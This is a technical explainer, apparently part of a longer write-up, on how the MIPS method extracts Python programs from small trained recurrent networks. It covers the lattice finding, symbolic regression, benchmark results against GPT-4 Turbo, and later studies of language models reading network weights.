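In a real network the points are slightly off the grid, and Euclid's algorithm works badly on such points. Suppose noise changes the area 3 in the example to 3.01. Dividing 4.5 by 3.01 leaves 1.49, and dividing 3.01 by 1.49 leaves 0.03 instead of 0. If the algorithm continues, it ends with a common divisor of 0.01, which gives a grid that is far too fine.

MIPS therefore treats a remainder below some tolerance as zero. With a tolerance of 0.1, the answer is 1.49, which is close enough. A second problem is that the error grew from 0.01 to 0.03 in only two divisions. To keep the number of divisions small, MIPS uses only the hidden states from a small region of the space.

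The right tolerance and the right size of region depend on the network, so MIPS tries many combinations. The tolerance runs from 0.001 to 1, and the share of the data from 0.1% to 100%. Each combination produces a candidate grid. MIPS then picks the grid with the shortest description length, which is the total of this cost over the hidden states:

```
log(1 + |k|²) + log(1 + ((A k + b − h) / 0.0001)²)
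```

The first part is the cost of writing down the label, and the second is the cost of correcting the distance between the grid point and the real hidden state. A grid that is too fine fits everything but needs huge labels. A grid that is too coarse has small labels but misses many points. The one-dimensional example shows the trade-off, with natural logarithms:

| Spacing | Offset | Labels for 1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7 | Cost of labels | Cost of misses | Total |
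|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 17, 32, 62, 77 | 29.5 | 0 | 29.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 3.9 | 38.5 | 42.4 |

Even the best grid may fit poorly, so MIPS also checks how well it reproduces the hidden states. The error is 0 for a perfect grid and 1 for no structure at all, and MIPS accepts the grid only if the error is below a threshold. According to the journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box*, any threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 would give the same results. However, a grid can pass the check and still give a few states the wrong integers, which is enough to spoil the next step.

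The researchers sometimes got better results by instead adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularization) during training. This tended to line up the grid with the coordinate axes, which made the grid easier to find.

### A shortcut for affine networks

If the update function f is affine, or very nearly so, MIPS doesn't have to search for the grid, because it can calculate the basis from the weights. Leave out the bias, which only shifts the grid. The hidden state starts at zero, so the first three states are:

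```
h_1 = V x_1
h_2 = V x_2 + W V x_1
h_3 = V x_3 + W V x_2 + W² V x_1
```

Because the inputs are whole numbers, every hidden state is a whole-number combination of V, WV, W²V and so on. These vectors are the candidates for the basis, and the "linear lattice finder" keeps as many of the longest ones as it needs.

The scrambled shift register from the previous section is a good test. Its weights were:

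```
W′ = [ −2  4 ]     V′ = [ 1 ]
     [ −1  2 ]          [ 1 ]
```

Here V′ is (1, 1), W′V′ is (2, 1), and every later vector is zero, so the first two vectors form the basis. After the inputs 3, 5 and 4, the hidden state was (14, 9), which is 4 × (1, 1) + 5 × (2, 1). Its label is therefore (4, 5), the current input and the previous one. This change of basis removes the scrambling without computing any greatest common divisors.

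In a trained register, the later vectors are tiny but not exactly zero, so the method picks the longest ones. But when a network keeps running totals, the vectors don't shrink. One benchmark task simulates a free body, where each input is a push that changes the velocity, which then changes the position. Written as (velocity, position), the candidate vectors are (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on, because an earlier push has had more time to move the body. Any two neighbours in this list form a basis for the whole grid. The method still works because the two longest vectors are neighbours.

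This step is useful even after the normalizers have done their work. They leave the simulated spring with a 60-degree rotation, whose weights aren't whole numbers. But turning a vector by 60 degrees twice gives the same result as turning it once and then subtracting the original. So W²V equals WV − V, and every later vector is also a whole-number combination of the first two. On this grid the rotation needs only integers, and the update in the finished program is:

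```
next_a = a + b - x - 57
next_b = -a + 121
```

### How regular is the storage?

*Opening the AI Black Box* concludes that these networks tend to store n integers linearly in n dimensions, with an offset and along directions that aren't at right angles. It attributes the skewed directions to the same freedom that makes the weights look random.

For affine networks, much of this follows from the algebra above, since whole-number inputs can only produce whole-number combinations of fixed vectors. All but one of the successful programs with two or more integer variables come from such networks. The exception checks whether the last two numbers are equal, and one of its two variables is only ever 0 or 1. So there is little evidence that networks with ReLUs also arrange several integers on a grid.

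Bits are arranged less regularly than integers, and their clusters don't always form parallelograms. The researchers suggest that a linear arrangement is less useful for bits because the operations that follow, such as working out a carry, are nonlinear.

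## How do the discrete states become a Python program?

Once every hidden state has a label made of bits or integers, two lookup tables describe the whole network. The table for f gives the next label for each observed pair of label and input, and the table for g gives the output for each label. The remaining step is symbolic regression, the search for the simplest formula that reproduces each table.

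MIPS finds a separate formula for each column. The adder has two state bits and one output, so it needs three formulas. The network that sums the last seven numbers stores seven integers and needs eight. This makes the search much smaller. If each of two columns has 65,000 candidate formulas, searching the columns separately takes at most 130,000 tries, while searching for both formulas together takes up to 4.2 billion.

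### Formulas for bits

In the adder, a is the output bit, b is the carry, and c and d are the two incoming bits. The full table has sixteen rows, but a has already done its job by the next step and doesn't affect what follows, so eight rows are enough:

| b (carry) | c | d | b + c + d | Next a (output) | Next b (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
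| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every column of bits has a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. To write it, take each row that has a 1 in the column, write an AND clause that is true for that row only, and join the clauses with OR. For the next carry this gives:

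```
(not b and c and d) or (b and not c and d) or (b and c and not d) or (b and c and d)
```

MIPS has a second option for symmetric functions, whose value doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Such a function depends only on how many inputs are 1, so MIPS can write it in terms of their sum. Both columns of the adder are symmetric. The next carry is 1 when the sum is 2 or 3, which gives `b+c+d>1`. The next output is 1 when the sum is odd, which gives `b ^ c ^ d`, because a chain of XORs (`^` in Python) is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

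MIPS keeps the shortest correct candidate. For the carry, that means 7 characters instead of 84.

MIPS evidently removes irrelevant inputs such as `a` before it tests for symmetry, though *Opening the AI Black Box* doesn't mention this step. If `a` were still among the inputs, swapping it with `b` could change the next carry, and the function would not count as symmetric.

### Correct formulas that aren't the simplest

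Only 16 of the 256 possible functions of three bits are symmetric. For the others, MIPS can only use the DNF, which can be needlessly long.

The benchmark task `Bit_Dot_Prod_Mod2` is an example. It reads two bit strings and counts the positions where both have a 1. The output is 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The program needs one bit of memory, a, and its inputs are b and c. The update that MIPS produced for a joins four clauses with OR:

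| Clause | Values of a, b and c that make it true |
|---|---|
| `not a and b and c` | 0, 1, 1 |
| `a and not b and not c` | 1, 0, 0 |
| `a and not b and c` | 1, 0, 1 |
| `a and b and not c` | 1, 1, 0 |

If a is 0, only the first clause can be true, and it requires b and c to both be 1. If a is 1, the other three clauses cover every case except the one where b and c are both 1. So a keeps its value unless both inputs are 1, in which case it flips. That is a XOR (b AND c), or in Python:

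```
next_a = a ^ (b and c)
```

The two formulas agree on all eight rows, but the short one makes the algorithm obvious. MIPS didn't find the short formula because the function isn't symmetric. A 1 in a alone gives 1, while a 1 in b alone gives 0. Adding the algebraic normal form as a candidate would have fixed this case. Every Boolean function has such a form, which joins AND terms with XOR, and here it is exactly the short formula.

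Formulas based on sums can also be longer than necessary. For the parity of the number of zeros, MIPS generated `a+b==0 or a+b==2`, which is equivalent to `a==b` when `a` and `b` are bits.

In the program for bitwise AND, the formula for `next_a` has six clauses, although `c and d` would give the same outputs. Two of the six clauses are there only because the network has redundant states. Simplifying the formula can't remove that redundancy, because it is already in the table before the regression. MIPS would first have to merge the equivalent states.

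### The finished adder

MIPS puts the formulas into a fixed Python template. This is the result for binary addition (the notes after each `#` are explanations and not part of the MIPS output):

```
def f(s,t):
    a = 0;b = 0;                 # start with output 0 and carry 0
    ys = []                      # the list of outputs
    for i in range(10):          # one pass for each position
        c = s[i]; d = t[i];      # read the two incoming bits
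        next_a = b ^ c ^ d       # f: the new output bit
        next_b = b+c+d>1         # f: the new carry
        a = next_a;b = next_b;   # replace the old state
        y = a                    # g: the output is a itself
        ys.append(y)             # store it
    return ys
```

The template contains what all RNNs of this form share. The first line of the function sets the variables to the label of the starting state, where the network's hidden values are all zero. The loop then reads the inputs, applies f and then g, and stores the output. Only the starting values, the formulas, the number of variables and inputs, and the length of the loop (10 or 20 steps) differ between tasks. The template turns a set of formulas into a program with a loop, whereas ordinary symbolic regression produces a single formula.

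The `next_` variables hold the new values so that every formula uses the old state. For example, the program for the parity of the last two bits computes `next_a = c` and `next_b = a ^ c`, where `c` is the current bit and `a` is the previous one. If it overwrote `a` immediately, the second formula would compute `c ^ c`, which is always 0.

To add 3 and 3, write each number with the lowest bit first and fill it up with zeros to ten places, giving 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The program then does the following:

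| Position | c | d | Old carry b | b + c + d | Output | New carry b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output begins 0, 1, 1, which is 2 + 4 = 6. (Python stores the result of `b+c+d>1` as True or False, but it treats these as 1 and 0 in arithmetic.)

Engineers call this algorithm a ripple-carry adder, because the carry passes from one position to the next. The program handles exactly ten positions and drops any carry left at the end, so 1023 + 1 gives 0. Changing only the 10 in `range(10)` lets it add longer numbers. The researchers proved the ten-bit version correct with the verification tool Dafny.

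### Formulas for integers

For integers, MIPS first checks whether a column is a linear function of the variables and inputs, plus a constant. If so, it fits the coefficients by ordinary linear regression, rounds them to whole numbers, and simplifies multiplications by 0 and 1.

This always suits a network whose f is affine. Put h = Ak + b, the grid from the integer autoencoder, into the update Wh + Vx + bias and solve for the new label:

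```
new k = (A⁻¹ W A) k + (A⁻¹ V) x + constant
```

The new label is still an affine function of the old label and the input, whichever grid basis MIPS chooses. Some bit tasks also get linear formulas. For example, the program for bitwise NOT stores the input and outputs `-a+1`.

If the column isn't linear, MIPS tries formulas one after another. This search comes from AI Feynman, a system for symbolic regression, which means recovering formulas from tables of numbers. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) used AI Feynman to recover all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. *Weights to Code* also uses symbolic regression to extract programs from transformers.

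The search writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the numbers it works on and therefore needs no brackets. For example, `aAc-` means "take a, take its absolute value, take c, subtract", or |a| − c. These are the available operations:

| Symbol | Meaning | Numbers it takes |
|---|---|---|
| `>` | add 1 | 1 |
| `<` | subtract 1 | 1 |
| `~` | change the sign | 1 |
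| `A` | absolute value | 1 |
| `D` | 1 if the number is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| `H` | presumably a step function, 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones | 1 |
| `+`, `-`, `*` | add, subtract, multiply | 2 |
| `%` | remainder after division | 2 |

(Both versions of *Opening the AI Black Box* list `H` without defining it.)

MIPS first goes through templates, which specify only how many numbers each symbol takes. A variable or constant is written as 0, an operation on one number as 1, and an operation on two numbers as 2. The template 002 is valid because two numbers come before an operation that needs two, as in `ba-`. The template 02 is invalid because the operation needs two numbers and has only one. For each valid template, MIPS tries every choice of symbols.

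Formulas can have at most six symbols, which allows 38 templates. With two variables and no constants, these produce 64,918 formulas, and allowing a seventh symbol would add about 548,000 more. Udrescu and Tegmark note that a brute-force search for a long enough formula can take longer than the age of the universe. So when direct attempts fail, their system uses a neural network to help break the problem into simpler pieces. MIPS uses only the brute-force part because the lookup tables have already split the program into separate columns.

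The formulas that this search has to find in the successful programs are all short:

| Task | Formula in Python | Reverse Polish notation | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the current number | `abs(b)` | `bA` | 2 |
| Absolute difference of the last two numbers | `abs(b-a)` | `ba-A` | 4 |
| Whether the last two numbers are equal | `delta(c-b)` | `cb-D` | 4 |
| Running total modulo 3 | `(b+a)%3` | `ba+3%` | 5 |

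Python has no built-in `delta`, so that program also needs a small helper function for the operation `D`. The search must have had a constant such as 3 available for the last formula, because building 3 from 0 takes four symbols, `0>>>`, which would make the whole formula eight symbols long.

MIPS accepts a formula if it gives exactly the right answer on 100 data points. It can require an exact match because its labels are integers, whereas AI Feynman allows a small error because it works with decimals. A single wrong label among the 100 therefore makes MIPS reject the correct formula. If 1% of all labels are wrong, a random set of 100 includes at least one wrong label about 63% of the time.

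A formula can also pass the test but fail on some rarer input. The researchers may catch such an error later, because the finished program counts as a success only if it solves the task with 100% accuracy.

If no formula passes, MIPS returns the formula `a`, the first variable, as a placeholder. The template still produces a program that runs, but its answers are wrong. Several benchmark tasks need formulas longer than the six-symbol limit.

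### Where 99 and 884 come from

Many of the integer programs contain constants that have nothing to do with the task. The program for `Sum_All`, which outputs the running total of a list, is the clearest example. It fills the template with one starting value and two formulas:

```
starting value:   a = 884
update (f):       next_a = a-x
output (g):       y = -a+884
```

A person computing a running total would start at 0 and add each number. This program starts `a` at 884 and subtracts each number, so the inputs 3, 5 and 4 change `a` to 881, 876 and 872. The outputs are 3, 8 and 12.

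The cause is the integer autoencoder's free choice of which grid point to label 0 and in which direction to count. Here it gave the label 0 to the point for a total of 884 and counted backwards:

```
a = 884 − total
```

This labelling explains all three odd features. A total of 0 has the label 884, so the program starts at 884. Adding x to the total lowers the label by x, so the update is `a-x`. The output formula, `-a+884`, converts the label back to the total.

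Replacing `a` with `total = 884 - a` removes the constant. The new variable starts at 0, its update is `total + x`, and the output is `total`. MIPS doesn't make this last change of variable, although it would be easy to automate for a program like this one.

The constant doesn't limit how large a total the program can output either. Ten inputs of 99 add up to 990, which takes `a` down to −106, and the program still outputs 990. The formula works even for totals that never came up in the data, which a lookup table would have no row for.

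The 99s have the same origin. The inputs in many tasks evidently run from 0 to 99, and a reversed grid labels the largest input 0. The program that outputs the current number stores `-x+99` and then outputs `-a+99`. With two variables, each direction of the grid can be reversed independently. The program that outputs the previous number stores 99 minus the current number in `b` and at the next step sets `a` to `-b+99`, which restores the original number.

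An offset can also occur without a reversal. The program for the absolute difference of the last two numbers stores each number plus 100, presumably because its inputs go down to −100. Its output formula is `abs(b-a)`, which needs no constant because the subtraction cancels the offsets.

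## Which tasks did the method solve, and could a language model do the same?

The MIPS benchmark has 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand and tried to cover a wide range of things that an RNN could learn in principle. They kept at most six tasks from any group of very similar ones, such as summing the last few numbers. They deliberately included minimums, maximums, majorities and absolute values, because they expected networks with ReLUs to learn these more easily than other nonlinear functions.

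The 62 tasks include only those that the RNNs had learned to 100% accuracy, so the score of 32 out of 62 measures only extraction. It may overstate how often the whole process would work on a new task, because training could also fail.

### What 100% accuracy means

A network's outputs only need to be correct after rounding. The affine network for bitwise OR passed even though every output was off by ¼, with a loss of 0.0303.

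The network that sums the last seven numbers has almost the same loss, 0.0301 on the test data, for a different reason. An affine network can compute this sum exactly, but training did not quite reach that solution, and a typical output was still off by about 0.25. The program that MIPS extracted is exact. If the input is a single 1 followed by zeros, the program outputs seven 1s and then only zeros. Its formulas are linear apart from constants that cancel out, so each number in any list also counts for exactly seven steps.

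### Results by family

The table groups the tasks into families, though *Opening the AI Black Box* does not. The last column shows results for GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers tried on the same tasks.

| Family | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of all numbers so far, or of the last 2 to 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Recalling the number from 0 to 5 steps back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
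| Bitwise XOR, OR, AND and NOT | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity of recent bits, all bits, or the number of zeros | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Differences, absolute values and equality | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Newtonian motion | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Addition in bases 2 to 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Running sums modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority (the most frequent number so far) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum and maximum so far | 2 | 0 | 2 |
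| Detecting even numbers, squares, palindromes, balanced parentheses and alternating bits | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **62** | **32** | **30** |

The total depends partly on how many similar tasks each family contains. Recalling a number from further back takes the same program with more slots, and MIPS gets a point for each version. Shifting a string of bits, one of the "other" tasks, is the same task with bits in place of numbers. But near-duplicates also count against MIPS when it fails them, as it did with the five running sums. If every row had equal weight, the score would be 47% instead of 52%.

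In the motion tasks, a force changes the velocity at each step, and the velocity changes the position. The force is the input itself for a free body, the input minus 1 for gravity, and the input minus the position for a spring. Each update only adds and subtracts, so these tasks are easier than they sound. The one that MIPS failed simulates motion in two directions in a magnetic field, where the force in each direction depends on the velocity in the other.

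The most surprising results are those for majority, minimum and maximum. The researchers had singled out these functions, along with absolute values, as a good match for ReLUs. Of the eight tasks in this group, MIPS solved only two, the absolute value of the current number and the absolute difference of the last two, while GPT-4 Turbo solved five. MIPS failed even on some tasks that were easy for a small network to learn. The networks for the minimum and the maximum have one hidden number and two ReLUs, the same size as the network for running parity, which MIPS solved.

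### Most of the successes are affine

Combining the published results with the published network sizes gives a breakdown that the article doesn't contain. (The confusion over whether the ReLUs belong to f or g makes no difference to these counts.)

| Network found by the search | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine throughout | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Contains ReLUs | 39 | 11 | 14 |

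MIPS almost always succeeded when the network was affine and usually failed when it wasn't. The two affine networks it failed on were for the magnetic field task and a task whose output alternates between 1 and 0 regardless of the input.

The affine successes are fairly weak evidence that MIPS can uncover an unknown algorithm. In 19 of the 21 (all but OR and AND, which rely on rounding), each output is a sum of the current and earlier inputs with fixed coefficients, plus a constant. Linear regression from the inputs to the outputs would find those coefficients without a neural network. In the spring task, for example, a single push of 1 moves the weight through the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and then the cycle repeats. Those six numbers determine the weight's position after any list of pushes.

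MIPS produces a loop with two variables, which is better than a list of coefficients. These tasks were also a real test of the normalizers and the integer autoencoder, which had to undo the scrambling of the weights, but there was no nonlinear computation to recover.

The 11 other successes did involve some:

| How much of the list the output depends on | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the current input | XOR, absolute value |
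| The last two or three inputs | parity of the last two bits, parity of the last three bits, equality, absolute difference |
| Everything so far | binary addition, running parity, parity of the number of zeros, parity of the positions where two strings both have a 1, running total modulo 3 |

Only the last five tasks need a nonlinear update applied repeatedly to its own earlier results, which is the main thing an RNN can do that a single formula can't. Three of the five store one parity bit, the modulo task stores a number from 0 to 2, and the adder, the largest, has four states. So MIPS recovered nonlinear algorithms with a memory, but only five very small ones.

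### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

The researchers ran their comparison in January 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model. For each task, the prompt contained two lists of length 10 from the training data, one of inputs and one of the correct outputs. The researchers asked the model to find a formula that turns the first list into the second and write it as Python code. The code also had to test itself on numbers from the lists and print "Success" or "Failure". A separate program extracted the code and ran it. The researchers made three attempts at each task and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded.

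| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| **MIPS solved it** | 19 | 13 |
| **MIPS failed** | 11 | 19 |

MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition, running parity and all three of the motion tasks it solved. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, including the minimum, the maximum, palindromes and dithering.

*Opening the AI Black Box* describes the two methods as "highly complementary", and together they solved 43 of the 62 tasks. But they shared 19 successes, slightly more than the 15 or so that two unrelated methods with the same success rates would share on average (30 × 32/62).

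GPT-4 Turbo's results are also uneven. It could sum the last four, five, six or seven numbers, but not the last two or three. It recognised when the last four bits alternated, but not the last three. It managed addition only in base 6. It's hard to believe base 6 was easier for it than base 2, so luck probably played a large part, both in the choice of lists and in the three attempts.

GPT-4 Turbo had far less information than MIPS. Each RNN in this benchmark trained on 4,096 examples per step for at least 10,000 steps, while GPT-4 Turbo received ten inputs and their outputs. Ten can be too few for a task such as outputting 1 for every perfect square and 0 for everything else. If the inputs run from 0 to 99, as they seem to in many of the tasks, one number in ten is a square, and a random list of ten numbers has a 35% chance of containing none. The outputs would then all be zeros, and nobody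 could guess the rule from them.

GPT-4 Turbo's count of 30 may also be too high. A program had to be 100% accurate to count, but the article only describes testing GPT-4 Turbo's code on the lists in the prompt. If that was the only test, some of the 30 programs could be wrong on other lists.

The researchers wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model couldn't, and in January 2024 it could. They write that the benchmark can never show MIPS outperforming a language model, because language models can write many kinds of program that MIPS can't. In the journal version, they add that their aim was to prove that fully automatic extraction is possible, not to beat other ways of synthesizing programs.

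### Newer models and programs from examples

The figure of 30 out of 62 is nearly three years old and now only of historical interest. The data and code are public, so it would be easy to rerun the test with a current model, but none of the following studies from 2026 does so. A current model would very likely do much better, since most of the tasks need only a few lines of Python. It would still fail on lists that don't contain enough information, unless the prompt included more examples.

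One solution is to request more examples from the user. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, start from the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. Their method first uses a language model to generate many Python programs that fit the examples so far. It runs them on a fixed sample of inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. It then picks the input whose correct output should narrow down the groups the most, requests that output from the user, and discards the programs that got it wrong. The method weights each program according to how likely the language model was to write it at the start, and stops when one group has more than half of the total weight.

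They also prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the starting weight of the correct group, and suppose that p is at most ½ and every answer supplies at least γ bits of information. Then the number of questions is at most:

```
floor( (1/γ) × log2( 1/(2p) ) ) + 1
```

If the correct group starts with a weight of 1/64 and each answer gives at least one bit, the method needs at most six questions. It can stop at a wrong group only if that group started with more weight than the correct one and fits every answer.

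This happens often. When Chan and Cotterell checked the heaviest group at the start, it was correct far less often than its weight implied. They tested the method on CodeARC, a collection of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, with up to 30 examples per function. Qwen2.5-32B had the best result, 41.5%, compared with 29.9% when it chose its own questions. The largest gain among the six models was 22 percentage points, but one model did worse with the new method. All six are small models with public weights and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these scores don't show what a frontier model could do.

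*DatalogBench* (2026) tests stronger models but describes its tasks in words. The models write programs in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Adding one input-output example to the prompt raised the average accuracy of six models by about 6 or 7 percentage points, depending on how the prompt described the data. Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result with an example, 75.7%. Traditional synthesizers that learn from input-output examples reached at most 36.0%, even under conditions that favored them. A language model can combine the description and examples with its knowledge of existing code, whereas MIPS has only the examples.

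### Can a language model read the weights?

Giving a language model the network itself is a closer parallel to MIPS. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported some success with this approach, using GPT-6 Astra. Given the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, and no tools, the model correctly named the game that the network had learned to play. It could also write the weights of a working game-playing network from scratch. Three days later, *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that the evidence was uneven. Some of the eight experiments covered thousands of trials, but others relied on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

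In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of the experiments over three days. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. Both models fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they must have been using the weights.

In a test very close to what MIPS does, the same group then asked both models to translate a network for the game Breakout into Python. The group let the models analyze the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also explained the strategy, which is to predict the column where the ball will land and move the paddle there, regardless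 of the bricks.

This network is far larger than any that MIPS converted, but Astra wrote its weights by hand, so it was a program to begin with. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000, which makes its units work like on-off switches. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero and a typical one is about 0.08. MIPS has to convert networks of this second kind, in which training has spread the algorithm over weights that look random.

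Astra did much worse at explaining trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained some on three new games and gave Astra the weights. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game each time. But it described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. Astra mostly recovered where things are on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights also shows, and missed how the game works.

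However, the two experiments differ in tool access as well as in where the weights came from. Astra could use Python on the handwritten network but had no tools for the trained ones. Goworek and colleagues did not ask either model to translate a trained network into code using tools, so it remains unclear how well that would work.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that a language model had similar trouble getting from the numbers to their meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the weights of trained image classifiers, about 125,000 for each network, again with no tools. It was good at local arithmetic and worked out, for instance, that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it tended to guess the meaning from famous datasets. In a network that classified satellite photos almost perfectly, it correctly linked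 a green feature to one of the outputs but called that output "frog", when it actually stood for trees.

In another test, Ahmed changed the order of the outputs in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos of vehicles and animals. The language model still found the group of outputs that belonged to vehicles, but it named the outputs according to the usual order and misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes it tried to interpret. Most of these experiments were run only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, also concludes that the ability is still at an early stage.

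Wrong guesses would be much less of a problem on the MIPS tasks because each guess would be a Python program, which, unlike the word "frog", can be run and compared with the network. A language model could propose a program for computing running parity, test whether it reproduces the network's outputs, and try again if it doesn't.

The networks are also tiny by comparison. According to the sizes in the journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box*, the running parity network has 11 weights and biases, and the binary addition network has 33. A current language model with access to Python could run either network on every short input and probably work out the rule from the outputs, without understanding the weights. Unlike MIPS, however, it would draw on human-written code from its training data.

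## Why did the other tasks fail?

In all 30 failures, the network did the task perfectly in testing, so the problem lay in the conversion. *Opening the AI Black Box* gives two main causes, with one example of each, and says that many of the failures were narrow. It doesn't discuss the other failed tasks individually, but its tables of network sizes and losses offer some clues.

### A few wrong integers

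The task `Diff_Abs_Values` outputs the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. In reverse Polish notation this is `cAbA-`, five symbols, within the limit of six. The researchers blame the failure on noise and nonlinearity. The hidden states come close to forming a finite state machine, but the integer autoencoder gives a few of them the wrong integer.

Here is what such a lookup table could look like (the numbers are invented):

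| Previous number | Current number | Output in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7 | 3 |
| −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | −7 |
| −88 | 60 | −27 |

The last output should be −28. A person would spot the rule and treat that row as an error. MIPS needs an exact match, so one such row can rule out the correct formula.

The network's own answers are very accurate. Its test loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.002, so noise in the outputs is probably not the trouble. Nonlinearity could do the damage by itself. The update has four ReLUs, which is enough for the following method, where x is the current number:

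```
next output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(stored) − ReLU(−stored) / 1.006
next stored = ReLU(x) − 1.006 × ReLU(−x)
```

Every output is exactly right, because the division by 1.006 undoes the stretching. But the stored positive numbers are 1 apart and the negative ones are 1.006 apart, so no grid with a sensible spacing fits both. A grid with spacing 1 correctly labels every number down to −83, but −84 is stored at −84.504 and gets the label −85. This is a guess about the trained network, but it would produce exactly the kind of table that the researchers describe.

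It would also explain why their remedy should work. They suggest learning the rule from a part of the data with a smaller range of numbers and then generalizing, though they don't report trying it. Between −20 and 20, every label would be right, and the formula found there would also hold for larger numbers.

### Information in the decimals

The second cause is what the researchers call continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the network is a finite state machine, but an RNN can also keep information in continuous variables. The researchers say this is why MIPS fails on the three majority tasks, in which the network outputs the most frequent number so far.

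A programmer would solve the simplest of these tasks, where the lists contain only 0s and 1s, by storing the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. This difference can grow without limit, so no finite state machine works for lists of every length, but a single integer variable does. It seems odd at first that MIPS didn't find that integer.

The size of the network suggests why. It has one hidden number and an affine output function, so the output is that number scaled and shifted. The output has to round to 0 or 1, but the hidden number also has to store the lead, so the lead can only affect the decimals that rounding removes. For example, a lead of one could give an output of 0.85 and a lead of two an output of 0.93. The test loss is consistent with this, since it corresponds to a typical error of 0.09.

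Training rewards outputs close to 0 and 1, which squeezes the larger leads together. The result is neither a regular grid nor a small number of clusters. Evenly spaced leads would be possible in principle, because an output of 0.55 still rounds to 1.

The network for balanced parentheses has the same structure and a typical error of 0.12. It probably hides the depth of nesting in the same way.

MIPS can sometimes solve a task even when the network stores information in the decimals. The network for the parity of the last two bits also has one hidden number, which must hold both the output and the latest bit. The network's typical error is about 0.19, as it would be if the four states gave outputs of −0.19, 0.19, 0.81 and 1.19. The four states form four clusters, so MIPS could label them with two bits, and it solved the task.

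For the majority tasks, the researchers suggest adding floating-point variables, which hold decimals, to the extracted programs. This would probably give a working program but not a very readable one. The update in the simplest majority network has 63 ReLUs, so for each input bit its graph can have up to 64 straight pieces. Recovering the integer lead that those decimals represent would be harder but far more useful.

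### Formulas that are too long

The published tables don't show where each conversion failed, so the explanations in the rest of the MIPS discussion are inferences.

The networks for the running minimum and maximum are almost ideal for MIPS. Each has one hidden number, two ReLUs and a test loss of zero. The output function is affine, so the hidden number must be the rescaled minimum or maximum, and its values lie on an even grid. MIPS therefore probably failed at finding the formula.

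| Task | What the program has to compute | Reverse Polish notation | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total modulo 3 (solved) | `(b+a)%3` | `ba+3%` | 5 |
| Base 3 addition, output digit | `(b+c+d)%3` | `bc+d+3%` | 7 |
| Base 3 addition, carry | 1 if `b+c+d` is above 2 | `bc+d+2-H` | 8 |
| Binary division by 3, remainder | `(2*a+b)%3` | `aa+b+3%` | 7 |
| Maximum so far | `b`, plus `a-b` if that is positive | `ab-ab-H*b+` | 10 |

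These formulas assume that `H` is a step function. MIPS can't use the textbook formula for the maximum, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, because it has no division. A six-symbol formula can contain at most three variables or constants, and none seems to give the maximum.

Addition in bases 3 to 7 has the same problem. The networks for bases 3, 4 and 5 have a test loss of zero, but the digit formula is one symbol over the length limit in every base. Binary addition does not have this problem because MIPS builds formulas for bits differently, with no limit on their length.

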